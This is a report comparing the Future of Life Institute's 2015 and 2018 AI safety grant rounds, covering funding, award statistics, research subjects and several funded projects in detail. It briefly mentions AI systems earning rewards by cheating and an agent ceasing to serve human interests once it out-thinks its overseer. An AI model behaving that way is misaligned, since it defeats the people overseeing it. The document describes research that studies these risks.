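# The Future of Life Institute's AI safety grants of 2015 and 2018 compared

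## The two rounds: money, selection and size

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons. Between 2015 and 2018 it ran two grant competitions for research in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. FLI announced the 2015 round in January 2015 and made 37 awards that July, to researchers in computer science, law, economics and ethics. It opened the 2018 round in December 2017 and made ten awards in July 2018. The 2018 round was open only to work related to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which FLI defined as AI that can do, or learn to do, all cognitive tasks better than humans. Elon Musk paid for most of the first round and all of the second.

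### The conference and the pledge

Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded FLI in 2014, according to its entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Tallinn is a founder of Skype, and Tegmark and Aguirre are physicists. Tegmark became FLI's president. In the early years the board worked unpaid, and volunteers did much of the other work.

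In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". It had 79 participants and three days of talks, and Tallinn alone paid for it, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report*. The conference led to an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", not only more capable. About 8,600 people signed it that year, including research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. FLI based its grant programme on a companion document on research priorities, which gave examples of the work the signatories had in mind.

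Musk attended the conference and then pledged $10 million. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015) welcomed the pledge on 15 January and expected most of the money to go to technical AI research, with the rest for related work in fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. Musk cited the letter as his reason, saying that leading AI researchers were calling safety important and that he agreed with them. A week later, Galef (2015) confirmed the donation on FLI's website in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, and FLI opened its first call for proposals the same day.

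### From call to payment

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the call for proposals for the 2015 round, describes a two-stage application process. Applicants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words, a budget sketch of at most 200 words and the curriculum vitae of the principal investigator, the researcher responsible for the grant. A panel assembled by FLI screened these and invited some applicants to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages, with a detailed budget. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals confidentially. A panel of scientists then ranked the proposals to decide the winners, and could adjust their budgets.

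To pass review, a proposal had to be "topical", meaning that it aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial, and "impactful", which FLI measured as expected good per dollar. The assessment of impact covered scientific merit, feasibility, the team's qualifications, the chance of opening new lines of inquiry, and tight budgeting. FLI wanted to fund work that would otherwise go undone, and warned that projects well suited to the National Science Foundation or a corporate laboratory would generally be poor candidates for its grants. It capped overhead, the share of a grant that a university keeps for its general running costs, at 15%.

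FLI kept nearly all of this for the second round. Its call for applications, the *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), added one factor to the list, the engagement of communities such as researchers outside North America and Europe. Applicants had 67 days between the call and the first deadline, up from 38 in the 2015 round according to FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015).

The larger change was in the grants applicants could request. In 2015 FLI offered project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, each for a small team working on one research project for up to three years. It also offered centre grants of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million to found a research centre on AI policy and forecasting. In 2018 it offered only project grants, of roughly $50,000 to $400,000.

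In both rounds the money reached researchers through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account whose sponsoring institution holds and invests the money until the donor directs it to pay out (Fortune, 2022). FLI collected and reviewed the applications and advised the fund on which grants to make. The fund made the grants and dealt with the grants offices of the winners' institutions. FLI followed the research through progress reports, and later instalments depended on satisfactory progress. Because FLI only advised the fund, the award lists show the amounts "recommended". The totals below are sums of those amounts and may differ from what researchers eventually received.

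### The awards in numbers

The figures in the table come from the award lists in FLI's annual reports for 2015 and 2018. The middle column leaves out the one centre grant and four grants for conferences and education, so that the table compares similar kinds of grants.

| | 2015 round, all awards | 2015 round, project grants only | 2018 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | about 300 | – | 181 teams |
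| Money requested | $105 million | – | $47 million |
| Awards | 37 | 32 | 10 |
| Sum of awards | $6,704,830 | $4,756,023 | $2,000,036 |
| Mean award | $181,212 | $148,626 | $200,004 |
| Median award | $125,000 | $129,624 | $222,374 |
| Smallest award | $20,000 | $20,000 | $78,289 |
| Largest award | $1,500,000 | $342,727 | $276,000 |
| Awards as a share of applicants | about 12% | – | 5.5% |
| Awards as a share of money requested | 6.4% | – | 4.3% |

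The second round had 30% of the first round's money, and an applicant's chance of winning was a little under half what it had been. The 2015 count of 300 applicants is approximate (FLI wrote "nearly 300" in one place and "over 300" in another), but no plausible correction would close the gap. The share of requested money that FLI granted fell less, because applicants in 2018 asked for about $260,000 on average, compared with $350,000 in 2015, when some requests were for centres.

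The median award was 78% higher in 2018 than in 2015, but the mean was only 10% higher. Much of the gap between these increases comes from one 2015 award, the $1.5 million centre grant that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute shared with CSER (University of Oxford, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015). That grant was 22% of the 2015 money, and without it the mean for that round falls to about $144,600.

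The increase in award size between 2015 and 2018 was at the bottom of the range. In 2015, 12 of the 37 awards were for less than $100,000, compared with only one of the ten in 2018. No award in 2018 was as large as the biggest project grant of 2015.

### Why the 2015 grants were small

The small awards of 2015 were partly deliberate. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that became the round's second funder, reported that after comments from the first-stage expert reviewers, FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. In a later review, Open Philanthropy described this as a decision to lower the average grant to fund more projects, and noted that it worried some applicants.

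The award list is consistent with this. Ten of the 32 project grants were for less than $100,000, the approximate minimum in FLI's call, and three of those ten were between $98,400 and $99,750.

The money was spread so thinly that several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were thinking of pulling out, because the likely grant no longer seemed worth the effort of applying. Those applicants stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between the two stages. Open Philanthropy thought budget pressure might have contributed, though it never had the chance to ask the applicants. A year and a half into the grants, its staff were surprised at how little many of the projects cost. A number of them were three-year projects averaging about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost.

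### Open Philanthropy's contribution

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the 2015 round. It had followed the round from the start because it was considering a contribution. Its programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-stage applications with the help of Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that with $6 million, the limit on Musk's share of the round, FLI would have to turn away a number of promising proposals. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. It decided the final amount at the review panel's meeting in late June, after looking mainly at the proposals whose funding depended on that amount.

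Open Philanthropy later estimated that about eight of the 37 winning projects had been below the funding cutoff when it decided to contribute. Some of the eight might have won grants anyway, since the panel could have trimmed other grants to keep them. Open Philanthropy's staff also influenced the selection directly. Dario Amodei sat on the review panel and argued for advancing 11 first-stage proposals. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants.

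Open Philanthropy's contribution also eased a problem with Musk's money, which had to be paid out evenly at $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project could draw only on the first year's $2 million. This left money in the second and third years that other projects starting in 2015 could not easily use, because most applicants wanted roughly equal sums each year. With Musk's money alone, FLI would have struggled to fund short projects and still spend its whole budget. Open Philanthropy's grant had no such restriction. Lempel also helped to redesign the budgets of about ten projects, stretching some over more years to fit Musk's terms. Those terms also required FLI to issue "multi-year" grants as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for researchers to plan and hire.

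### Three totals for the 2015 round

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published three different totals for the 2015 round, and none matches the sum of the grants on its own list. Its current programme page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The press release about the awards, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), gave about $7 million. Tegmark wrote $7.1 million in his message for the 2015 annual report, which also contains the list, and repeated that figure a year later in the *2016 Annual Report* (2017).

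The 37 awards listed for 2015 total $6,704,830. Published totals range from about $205,000 below that sum to about $395,000 above it. Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's grant together make $7,186,000, so the higher totals are closer to the money available than to the listed awards, but FLI does not explain how it calculated any of the published totals. The sum of the listed awards is the safest figure for comparing the rounds because it is the only one readers can check award by award. For 2018, FLI consistently reports a total of $2 million, which is $36 less than the sum of the ten awards.

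### The remaining $4 million

Musk had pledged $10 million, of which the 2015 round could use at most $6 million. In its July 2015 press release, FLI said it intended to spend the other $4 million on whichever areas emerged as most promising. It put out another version of the release under the headline *$11M AI safety research program launched*, a figure that fits Musk's whole pledge plus Open Philanthropy's grant.

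Three years later the second round paid out half of that $4 million. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, described both rounds as part of Musk's original $10 million and did not mention a balance. In the call for the 2018 round, FLI had promised only "millions more". FLI does not account for the other $2 million in its annual reports for 2016, 2017 (*2017 Annual Report*, 2018) and 2018, or on its current funding page, *Finances*. That page lists Musk as the source of "seed funding" but gives no amount.

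FLI's yearly accounts report that AI research made up 89% of its $2.9 million spending in 2015, 84% of $2.6 million in 2016, 61% of $2 million in 2017 and 75% of $3 million in 2018. That comes to about $8.2 million over four years, slightly less than the $8.7 million on the two award lists combined. These figures are too small to include another $2 million of research grants on top of the two rounds.

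None of these documents, including FLI's tax filings, shows how much of the $10 million Musk paid in or what happened to any remainder. The summary of the filings on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page lists net assets of $1.5 million at the end of 2017 and $1.2 million at the end of 2018, but does not separate Musk's payments from other gifts. Money in a donor-advised fund is also held by the sponsoring foundation, so it would not appear on FLI's balance sheet.

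The difference mattered to applicants, because another $2 million would have paid for ten more projects at the average 2018 award. That would have brought the total to twenty winners out of 181 teams, a success rate of 11%, close to that of 2015.

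## What the research was about

Between 2015 and 2018, the focus of FLI's calls for proposals shifted from making existing AI systems robust to making AGI safe. The grants it awarded only partly reflect that shift.

### The topic rules

In its 2015 call, FLI considered almost any project eligible if it aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. Its examples from computer science were verification (proving that a system has the properties its designers specified), validity (checking that a system that meets its specification does nothing unwanted), security against tampering, and human control. From other fields, it suggested legal liability for autonomous systems, a ban on some autonomous weapons, privacy, the labour market, and summer schools for AI students.

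FLI already gave priority to advanced AI in 2015, saying it would favour research that could keep AI beneficial "even if it comes to greatly supersede current capabilities". Applicants could either study advanced AI directly or work on a near-term problem whose solution was likely to be an important first step.

In 2018 FLI made this preference an eligibility requirement. A proposal had to relate directly to AGI or explain why the work was a "necessary stepping stone" towards safe and beneficial AGI. These two criteria were nearly the same as in 2015.

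The suggested topics also narrowed. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed 17 in *Examples of Possible RFP Topics for 2018 Grants* (2017), many drawn from two research agendas. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, is about accidents in machine learning systems, such as harmful side effects and rewards that a system can earn by cheating. "Agent Foundations", the agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, is about the mathematics of highly capable agents, including how an agent should reason about itself. Only one topic, races between AI developers, was about the behaviour of companies and states. Weapons, liability, privacy and jobs were absent, although FLI told applicants that the list was not exclusive.

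### How many awards were about AGI

One way to test the summary is to count the awards whose title or abstract gives AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence as the subject of study. Equivalent phrases such as "smarter-than-human" agents count, but passing mentions do not. Nine of the 37 awards of 2015 meet this criterion, based on the summaries in FLI's announcement and the amounts in its annual report.

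| Principal investigator | Object of study | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Policy for AI that exceeds human abilities | $1,500,000 |
| Benja Fallenstein | Mathematical models of aligned superintelligence | $250,000 |
| Bas Steunebrink | Keeping self-improving machines benevolent | $196,650 |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Which safety work to fund when the arrival date of human-level AI is uncertain | $119,670 |
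| Seth Baum | Routes to superintelligence and their risks | $100,000 |
| Seth Herd | Whether the goals of a brain-like AGI stay stable | $98,400 |
| Katja Grace | When human-level AI will arrive | $49,310 |
| Ramana Kumar | How a self-modifying agent can trust its successors | $36,750 |
| Bart Selman | Whether, and how fast, AI can pass human level | $24,950 |

Together these come to $2,375,730, which is 35% of the 2015 money and more than the whole 2018 round, but Bostrom's centre grant accounts for 63% of this total.

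Five more awards are borderline. Stuart Russell, whose project was on teaching machines human values, raises the possibility of AI that reasons better than people. Michael Webb studied tax policy during the transition to a fully automated economy, which would presumably need something like AGI. Adrian Weller proposed AI agents that police other agents, and Michael Wooldridge planned a code of ethics for AI researchers. Both mention superintelligence in passing. Anna Salamon's workshop was meant to help AI students reason about keeping a superintelligence aligned, but its subject was their reasoning. Including all five raises the count to 14 awards and the share to 46%.

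In the second round, only five of the ten winners satisfy the same rule by naming AGI or an equivalent in their abstracts on the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program* page: Allan Dafoe, Owain Evans, José Hernández-Orallo, Marcus Hutter and James Miller. They received $1,075,289, or 54% of the money, according to the award list in FLI's 2018 annual report.

Stefano Ermon, Dorsa Sadigh and Joshua Tenenbaum, who received a combined $500,000, do not mention AGI. Sadigh's examples are robot arms and self-driving cars. The other two winners, Peter Stone and The Anh Han, are borderline. Stone writes about agents with "general purpose" autonomy, and Han writes about a race towards "powerful AI systems", which is close to FLI's wording for its topic on races. Counting both as AGI research brings the 2018 share to 75%.

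By this measure, FLI was already funding AGI research in 2015, and the amount it spent on it fell by more than half in 2018. AGI research's share of the money rose because FLI stopped funding most other subjects. Among project grants alone, the share rose more steeply, from 18% to 54%.

The count depends on short public texts, so it may miss arguments for relevance to AGI that the 2018 winners made in their confidential full proposals. It also treats every project that does not name advanced AI as unrelated to it, a view the funders did not share. In *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy argued that it was too early to know which lines of research would matter once AI became dangerous, so it welcomed the breadth of the proposals. For example, it valued Ermon's 2015 project on reliable probabilistic reasoning because an advanced system may need to recognise its own uncertainty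 and ask for help.

### The awards by subject

The next table sorts all 47 awards by main subject. Some could go in more than one row, such as Francesca Rossi's 2015 project on building ethical principles into groups of people and machines that decide together.

| Main subject | 2015 winners | 2015 money | 2018 winners | 2018 money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, verification and security | Aiken, Dietterich, Ermon, Li, Liang, Platzer, Rubinstein, Ziebart | $1,360,394 (20%) | – | – |
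| Explaining decisions | Veloso | $200,000 (3%) | – | – |
| Human values, ethics and oversight | Christiano, Conitzer, Evans, Ouyang, Rossi, Russell, Sotala, Weld, Weller | $1,464,689 (22%) | Evans, Sadigh | $475,000 (24%) |
| Cooperation among several agents | Parkes | $200,000 (3%) | Ermon, Stone, Tenenbaum | $450,000 (22%) |
| Theory of highly capable agents | Fallenstein, Herd, Kumar, Steunebrink | $581,800 (9%) | Hernández-Orallo, Hutter, Miller | $574,289 (29%) |
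| Forecasting, strategy and governance | Baum, Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt, Grace, Selman | $1,793,930 (27%) | Dafoe, Han | $500,747 (25%) |
| Law, weapons and research ethics | Asaro, Roff, Wooldridge | $378,892 (6%) | – | – |
| Jobs and financial markets | Vardi, Webb, Wellman | $345,318 (5%) | – | – |
| Education and general meetings | Salamon, Steinhardt, Wallach | $379,807 (6%) | – | – |

Robustness received a fifth of the 2015 money and had no award of its own in 2018. Human values and governance kept roughly the same share. The theory of highly capable agents received almost the same sum in both rounds, so its share was much larger in the smaller 2018 round. Funding for research on cooperation among several agents grew the most proportionally. The usual summary of the change, "from robustness to AGI", is right about robustness but leaves out cooperation.

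For 2015, FLI had published a rough expected split between disciplines of 50% for computer science, 20% for policy, 15% for law, ethics and economics, and 15% for education. On the classification above, the actual shares were about 57%, 27%, 11% and 6%, with education furthest below its expected share.

In 2018 FLI expected about 70% of the funding to go to computer science and related technical fields and 30% to everything else, from economics and law to outreach. Dafoe, Han and Miller, an economist, received 29%, so the awards matched this split almost exactly if those three count as the non-technical winners. But Han's methods are mathematical and computational, and counting that grant as technical would cut the non-technical share to 18%.

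### What disappeared

Several of the discontinued subjects concerned effects of AI that people could already observe. Heather Roff's project ($136,918) examined what "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons should require. Governments were using the phrase in United Nations talks without agreeing on what it meant. Roff planned a public dataset of existing and emerging semi-autonomous weapons, and described the problem as already pressing.

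Michael Wellman ($200,000) studied trading algorithms, which already dominated many financial markets. He planned to simulate markets full of such traders, search for weaknesses they could exploit, and trace how a sudden mispricing might spread through networks of debt. Webb ($76,318) looked for the best way to adjust taxes and subsidies over time as machines replace workers. Redistribution becomes more necessary as more people lose their jobs, but the taxes that fund it discourage the effort behind further progress. Moshe Vardi ($69,000) proposed a one-day summit in Washington on AI and work.

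Manuela Veloso's project ($200,000) was meant to let people ask a robot why it had acted as it did. Veloso planned to produce the answers from the robot's logged sensor readings and actions, and to test this on mobile service robots and small drones. FLI's 2018 topic list left out weapons and jobs but still included AI systems that explain decisions while making them. The topic rule alone therefore does not explain why no 2018 award went to this subject. FLI published only the winning proposals, so there is no way to tell whether the panel rejected work on explanation or received no strong applications.

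### Acting in an unfamiliar world

Thomas Dietterich's 2015 project ($200,000) and Hutter's 2018 project ($276,000) are both about agents that must act without knowing their surroundings, but the projects make opposite assumptions about how many possibilities the agent can consider.

Dietterich worked on "unknown unknowns", the aspects of the world that a system's designers did not anticipate. A self-driving car can estimate the chance of events its model covers, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, but not of events the model leaves out, and it may be overconfident as a result.

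For systems that classify things, Dietterich proposed extending a method called conformal prediction, according to the technical abstract on FLI's page for the round. The standard method returns a set of possible labels instead of a single guess. Suppose a system has learned to label photographs as cats or dogs. For each new photograph, it tries both labels and scores how odd each pairing looks compared with earlier examples. It then rejects a label if, say, fewer than 5% of those examples were at least as odd. The remaining set contains the right label at least 95% of the time, provided the new photographs come from the same source as the old ones.

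A photograph of a fox breaks that condition, and the standard method might return "dog". Dietterich wanted to base the score on anomaly detection, which measures how much an input differs from the earlier data. The fox should then look unusual under both labels, so the system can reject both and ask a person.

Dietterich proposed that systems that choose actions should first rule out those that might be unsafe, then choose the best of the remaining ones. A standard agent instead picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Dietterich's agent would also track as many variables as possible, because a system can detect an unexpected side effect only in something it measures.

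Hutter started from an idealised agent called AIXI, which is central to a theory known as universal AI. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in. Each environment corresponds to a computer program, and a program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A 10-bit program therefore counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one, so AIXI favours simple explanations. As observations come in, AIXI discards the programs that fail to reproduce them. To choose an action, it calculates how much reward each possible plan would earn under every remaining program, adds up the results by weight, and takes the first step of the best plan. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, so AIXI is a theoretical standard rather than a practical design.

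In the abstract, Hutter names four gaps in the theory:

- **It does not model itself reliably.** AIXI stands outside its environment and exchanges only actions and observations with it. Because AIXI is not computable, none of the programs it considers is an exact description of AIXI, and it has no proper way to represent the fact that something in the world could damage or alter it.
- **It covers only one agent.** A world that contains a second AIXI is not computable either, so it is missing from the list of possible worlds.
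- **It does not explore safely.** An agent that learns by trying things may try something it cannot undo.
- **It lacks a way to specify goals that match human values.** The theory takes the reward as given.

Dietterich's agent has to assume that its model is incomplete. AIXI's list of possible worlds already includes every computable one, and the most important thing missing from it is AIXI itself. Hutter aimed to extend the theory to agents that are part of the world they reason about, so that researchers could study mathematically how to control a superintelligent agent.

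This line of work predates the AGI-only call, since Fallenstein's 2015 project at MIRI also sought a theory of agents embedded in their environment. By 2016 the first round's publications included *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, in which Jan Leike and colleagues worked on how such agents can reason correctly about one another.

### From liability to AI races

Peter Asaro's 2015 project ($116,974) was about what the law should do when an autonomous system causes harm. Asaro's examples included shopping assistants and self-driving cars. The usual legal approaches are hard to apply because the people who build or deploy such a system may be unable to predict what it will do, and the system is not a legal person that a court can hold responsible. Asaro planned to separate three senses of agency (causing an event, being answerable for it in law, and being morally responsible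 for it), review how existing law assigns liability, and write a book with recommendations for policymakers. A first paper, on "the liability problem", came out in 2016. In an article excerpted on Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk Hopes These Researchers Can Save Us from Superintelligent AI* page, Asaro said that AIs would be "largely indifferent to us" but could do great harm if badly designed.

The governance grants of 2018 were about institutions that did not yet exist. Dafoe ($276,000) cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave at least a one-in-twenty chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The programme had four workstreams:

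- AI research and policy thinking in China
- the changing relationship between governments and AI companies
- ways to verify that parties to an agreement on AI are keeping to it
- the properties of AI systems that could shape how states approach governing them

The 2015 round had already funded governance research through Bostrom's centre grant, which was also for long-term AI policy. In the 2018 round, governance was the only kind of policy research.

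Han ($224,747) studied which rewards or penalties, from other developers or from an institution, would make competing developers follow safety rules. The project used evolutionary game theory, which models how behaviour spreads when people copy whatever succeeds. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts published a model of this kind in *To Regulate or Not* (2020).

In a simplified form of the model, two teams race for a large prize. A team that skips safety precautions works s times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained. Teams that finish together split the prize. If the prize is large enough to outweigh all other costs and benefits, the average payoffs per unit of time are as follows, where 1 is the payoff of a safe team that wins alone.

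| | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe team | s(1 − p) | s(1 − p)/2 |

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe teams when p is greater than 1 − 1/s. But safety spreads by imitation only if a safe team does better on average than an unsafe one against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents, which requires p to be greater than 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, outside incentives would help, because everyone would be better off if all teams were safe, yet imitation leads them to be unsafe. Above 78%, incentives are unnecessary because the danger is enough to deter teams from skipping precautions. Below 33%, enforcing safety makes the teams worse off by slowing them down, a drawback that Han had already raised in the grant abstract.

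The lower threshold depends on the strong assumption that a disaster hurts only the team that caused it. If bystanders suffer too, safety becomes worth enforcing at much lower levels of risk. Liability law can correct for this by making the careless team pay for the harm it does to others, as long as a court can settle who is responsible, which was Asaro's question. Liability law would do little about the extinction-level outcomes Dafoe had in mind, because no one would survive to bring a case.

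## Who was funded, and who returned

The subject of the grants changed between the rounds, and so did almost all of the people leading them. Only two researchers led grants in both rounds. Owain Evans of Oxford received $227,212 in 2015 and $225,000 in 2018, and Stefano Ermon of Stanford received $250,000 and then $100,000. The other eight winners in 2018 were new, and they received 84% of that round's money.

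There may be more overlap among co-investigators, but FLI named only each grant's leader. None of the eight newcomers appears on FLI's list of 43 publications from the first round, though most entries give only the first author. Some newcomers' colleagues had contact with the first round. Researchers from Marcus Hutter's university in Canberra and Peter Stone's in Texas attended workshops that MIRI ran in June 2016, which FLI counts among those it funded.

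### Evans: from bad choices to divided questions

Evans's first project was about inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what people want from what they do. The usual method assumes that people choose well, apart from random mistakes. If someone smokes every day but wishes to quit, the method therefore wrongly infers that they value smoking.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds two systematic kinds of error into its method, false beliefs and inconsistency over time. All three authors acknowledge the FLI grant. The paper models inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + d. On this rule, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth $55 now. A month ahead, the person prefers the larger sum, because $110 after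 31 days is worth $3.44 and $100 after 30 days is worth $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person switches back and takes the $100.

In the paper's main example, a "naive" walker who prefers a vegetarian café takes the shortest route there, not foreseeing that it passes a tempting doughnut shop, and gives in. A "sophisticated" walker with the same tastes foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. The algorithm calculates how likely the observed walk would be under many combinations of tastes, beliefs and biases, and gives more weight to the combinations that explain it best. It infers that the naive walker values the café only a little more than the doughnuts, because a walker who preferred doughnuts would have gone straight to another doughnut shop nearer the start, and one who valued the café far more would have resisted.

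Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm's inferences with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people who had evidence that the walker liked the café rated temptation as the best explanation of both routes. In the second, 71 people without that evidence wrote their own explanations. The three most common kinds of explanation matched the algorithm's top three, but false beliefs and simple preferences were more common than temptation.

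The third experiment was the hardest test, because the walker chose doughnuts twice and the café only once. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 participants agreed. The margin of error was seven points, so an even split is also possible, but that would still count against the standard method, which treats two visits out of three as a preference for doughnuts. Agreement with onlookers is a weak measure of success, though, since onlookers can be wrong about what someone wants. The authors called for a better standard and more realistic settings.

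The general problem is still open. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who choose badly because they are still learning. It proves that some methods can recover such a person's goals under certain conditions, and that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

By 2018 Evans had turned to a different approach. In the 2018 abstract, on the Future of Life Institute's page for the round, Evans called existing approaches, including inverse reinforcement learning, "arguably not safely scalable". Evans worried that an agent could stop serving human interests once it could out-think the person overseeing it.

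Evans proposed to study an alternative from Paul Christiano called iterated distillation and amplification. It repeats two steps:

1. **Amplification.** A person answers hard questions by splitting them into parts and passing the parts to an AI assistant. Together they are slow, but more capable than either alone.
2. **Distillation.** Developers train a new assistant to give the same answers quickly. The person then works with the new assistant, and the cycle starts again.

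Suppose the person always splits a question into five parts. The first team can handle five parts' worth of work. If no ability is lost in training, the next assistant can do that much alone, so the person and five copies of it can handle 25 parts' worth, and the next team 125. Each new assistant learns from a person helped by many copies of its predecessor, so the overseer should always be more capable than the assistant in training.

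This works only if people can divide hard questions into small, mostly independent tasks, an idea known as factored cognition. Evans planned to test it with people standing in for the future assistants. If 200 people had to check a 200-page contract for contradictions, and each could read only one page, they might write summaries for others to compare. A conflict between a rent of $900 on page 12 and $950 on page 180 would then show up only if both summaries mentioned the rent. The experiments were meant to show whether some way of dividing the work avoids losing such details.

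Repeated failure would have counted against Christiano's proposal, but success would have supported only the amplification step, because experiments with human volunteers cannot test whether a trained assistant stays faithful to its overseer. FLI has not published a list of papers from the second round, so this grant's results are harder to identify than those of first-round grants.

Christiano had worked on a related problem with a $50,000 grant in the 2015 round, studying AI systems that do what their operator would have told them to do if consulted. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's announcement, one difficulty was how operators could oversee work too complex for them to understand unaided. Evans's second grant funded research on a possible solution to this problem.

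### Ermon: from one reasoner to several agents

Ermon's first project dealt with reasoning under uncertainty, as when a self-driving car estimates the chance that a pedestrian will cross. Exact methods become too slow on large problems, and most fast methods offer no guarantee of accuracy. Ermon wanted methods that were fast enough for large problems and came with a "certificate" of accuracy.

Many questions about probability can be answered by counting. To estimate how likely the pedestrian is to cross, for example, a computer can count the situations that fit the evidence and those among them in which the pedestrian crosses. But with only 30 yes-or-no variables, there are already about a billion combinations to check. A faster method is to pick some of the variables at random and keep only the situations in which an even number of them are true, which removes about half. If some situations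 usually remain after seven such rounds but none after eight, there were roughly 2⁷, or 128, to begin with. The computer only has to check whether any situations remain, and repeating this with new random choices makes the estimate more reliable.

The cuts are most reliable when each includes about half the variables, but such long conditions are hard for a computer to work with. Short ones are easier, but they tend to keep or remove similar situations together, because a cut treats two situations that differ in one variable alike unless it includes that variable. *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting* (2015), by Zhao and colleagues including Ermon, is on FLI's list of first-round publications. It proves that for one class of large problems with m cuts, it is enough to include each variable with a probability proportional to (log m)²/m, which shrinks towards zero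 as the problem grows. The proof concerns very large problems, so it does not establish how short the cuts can be in a problem of ordinary size.

Ermon's second project was about inferring the goals of several agents at once. For example, two drivers might meet at a crossing, where one of them values getting across at 1, waiting at 0 and a collision at −3. If this driver chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to its value, they go 73% of the time when the other car waits, but only 5% when the other car goes. An algorithm that ignored the other car might conclude that the driver prefers waiting.

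*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) applies the same rule to groups. Each agent in turn responds to what the others are doing, and is more likely, but never certain, to choose better actions. The approach extends a single-agent method that Brian Ziebart, another 2015 grantee, published in 2008.

The algorithm sets two programs against each other. One imitates the experts, and the other, the discriminator, tries to tell the imitated actions from the real ones. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) had already used such a contest to copy groups of experts in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Their team included Ermon and Dorsa Sadigh, who both won grants in 2018. But once the imitation is perfect, the discriminator rates every action as 50% likely to be real, so its ratings don't reveal what the experts wanted.

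Yu and colleagues solved this by fixing the form of the discriminator's rating as D = eᶠ/(eᶠ + q), where q is the probability that the imitator takes an action and f is a score the discriminator learns for that action. When D reaches one half, f equals log q, so the score still shows which actions the experts favoured.

They tested the method in simulated games with two or three agents. In one, three agents had to cover three landmarks. The experts scored about −43 and agents acting at random −391. The earlier method scored −53 and the new one −48, which halved the gap to the experts. In a game where one agent tries to keep another from a target, the correlation between inferred and true rewards averaged 0.69, up from 0.45. Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020) noted in *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic* that the method needed a lot of data and that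 its developers had tried it with only a few agents. Other researchers have since built on both methods, according to *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

It is unclear how much of this FLI paid for. Yu and colleagues thank the National Science Foundation, two US military research offices and three companies or company institutes, but not FLI. The earlier paper appeared in July 2018, the month FLI announced the awards, so Ermon's group had started working on the subject before the grant.

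After the first round, Open Philanthropy became more concerned that some applicants might use the label "safety research" for work they would have done anyway. Ermon's case does not show that this happened, since the grant may have paid for other papers or for more work on the same subject.

### The institutions

In the next table, the 2015 affiliations come from *Making a Difference*, the Future of Life Institute's annual report for that year, and the 2018 affiliations come from Conn's announcement of the awards. Oxford's 2015 total includes the $1.5 million for the centre it shared with Cambridge.

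| Institution | 2015 awards | 2015 money | 2018 awards | 2018 money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 3 | $1,852,212 | 1 | $225,000 |
| Stanford | 5 | $770,341 | 2 | $350,000 |
| Yale | 1 | $180,000 | 1 | $276,000 |
| Cambridge | 2 | $86,750 | 1 | $220,000 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 2 | $400,000 | – | – |
| Berkeley | 2 | $392,727 | – | – |
| MIRI | 2 | $299,310 | – | – |
| 19 others | 20 | $2,723,490 | – | – |
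| Australian National University | – | – | 1 | $276,000 |
| Teesside | – | – | 1 | $224,747 |
| Texas | – | – | 1 | $200,000 |
| MIT | – | – | 1 | $150,000 |
| Smith College | – | – | 1 | $78,289 |

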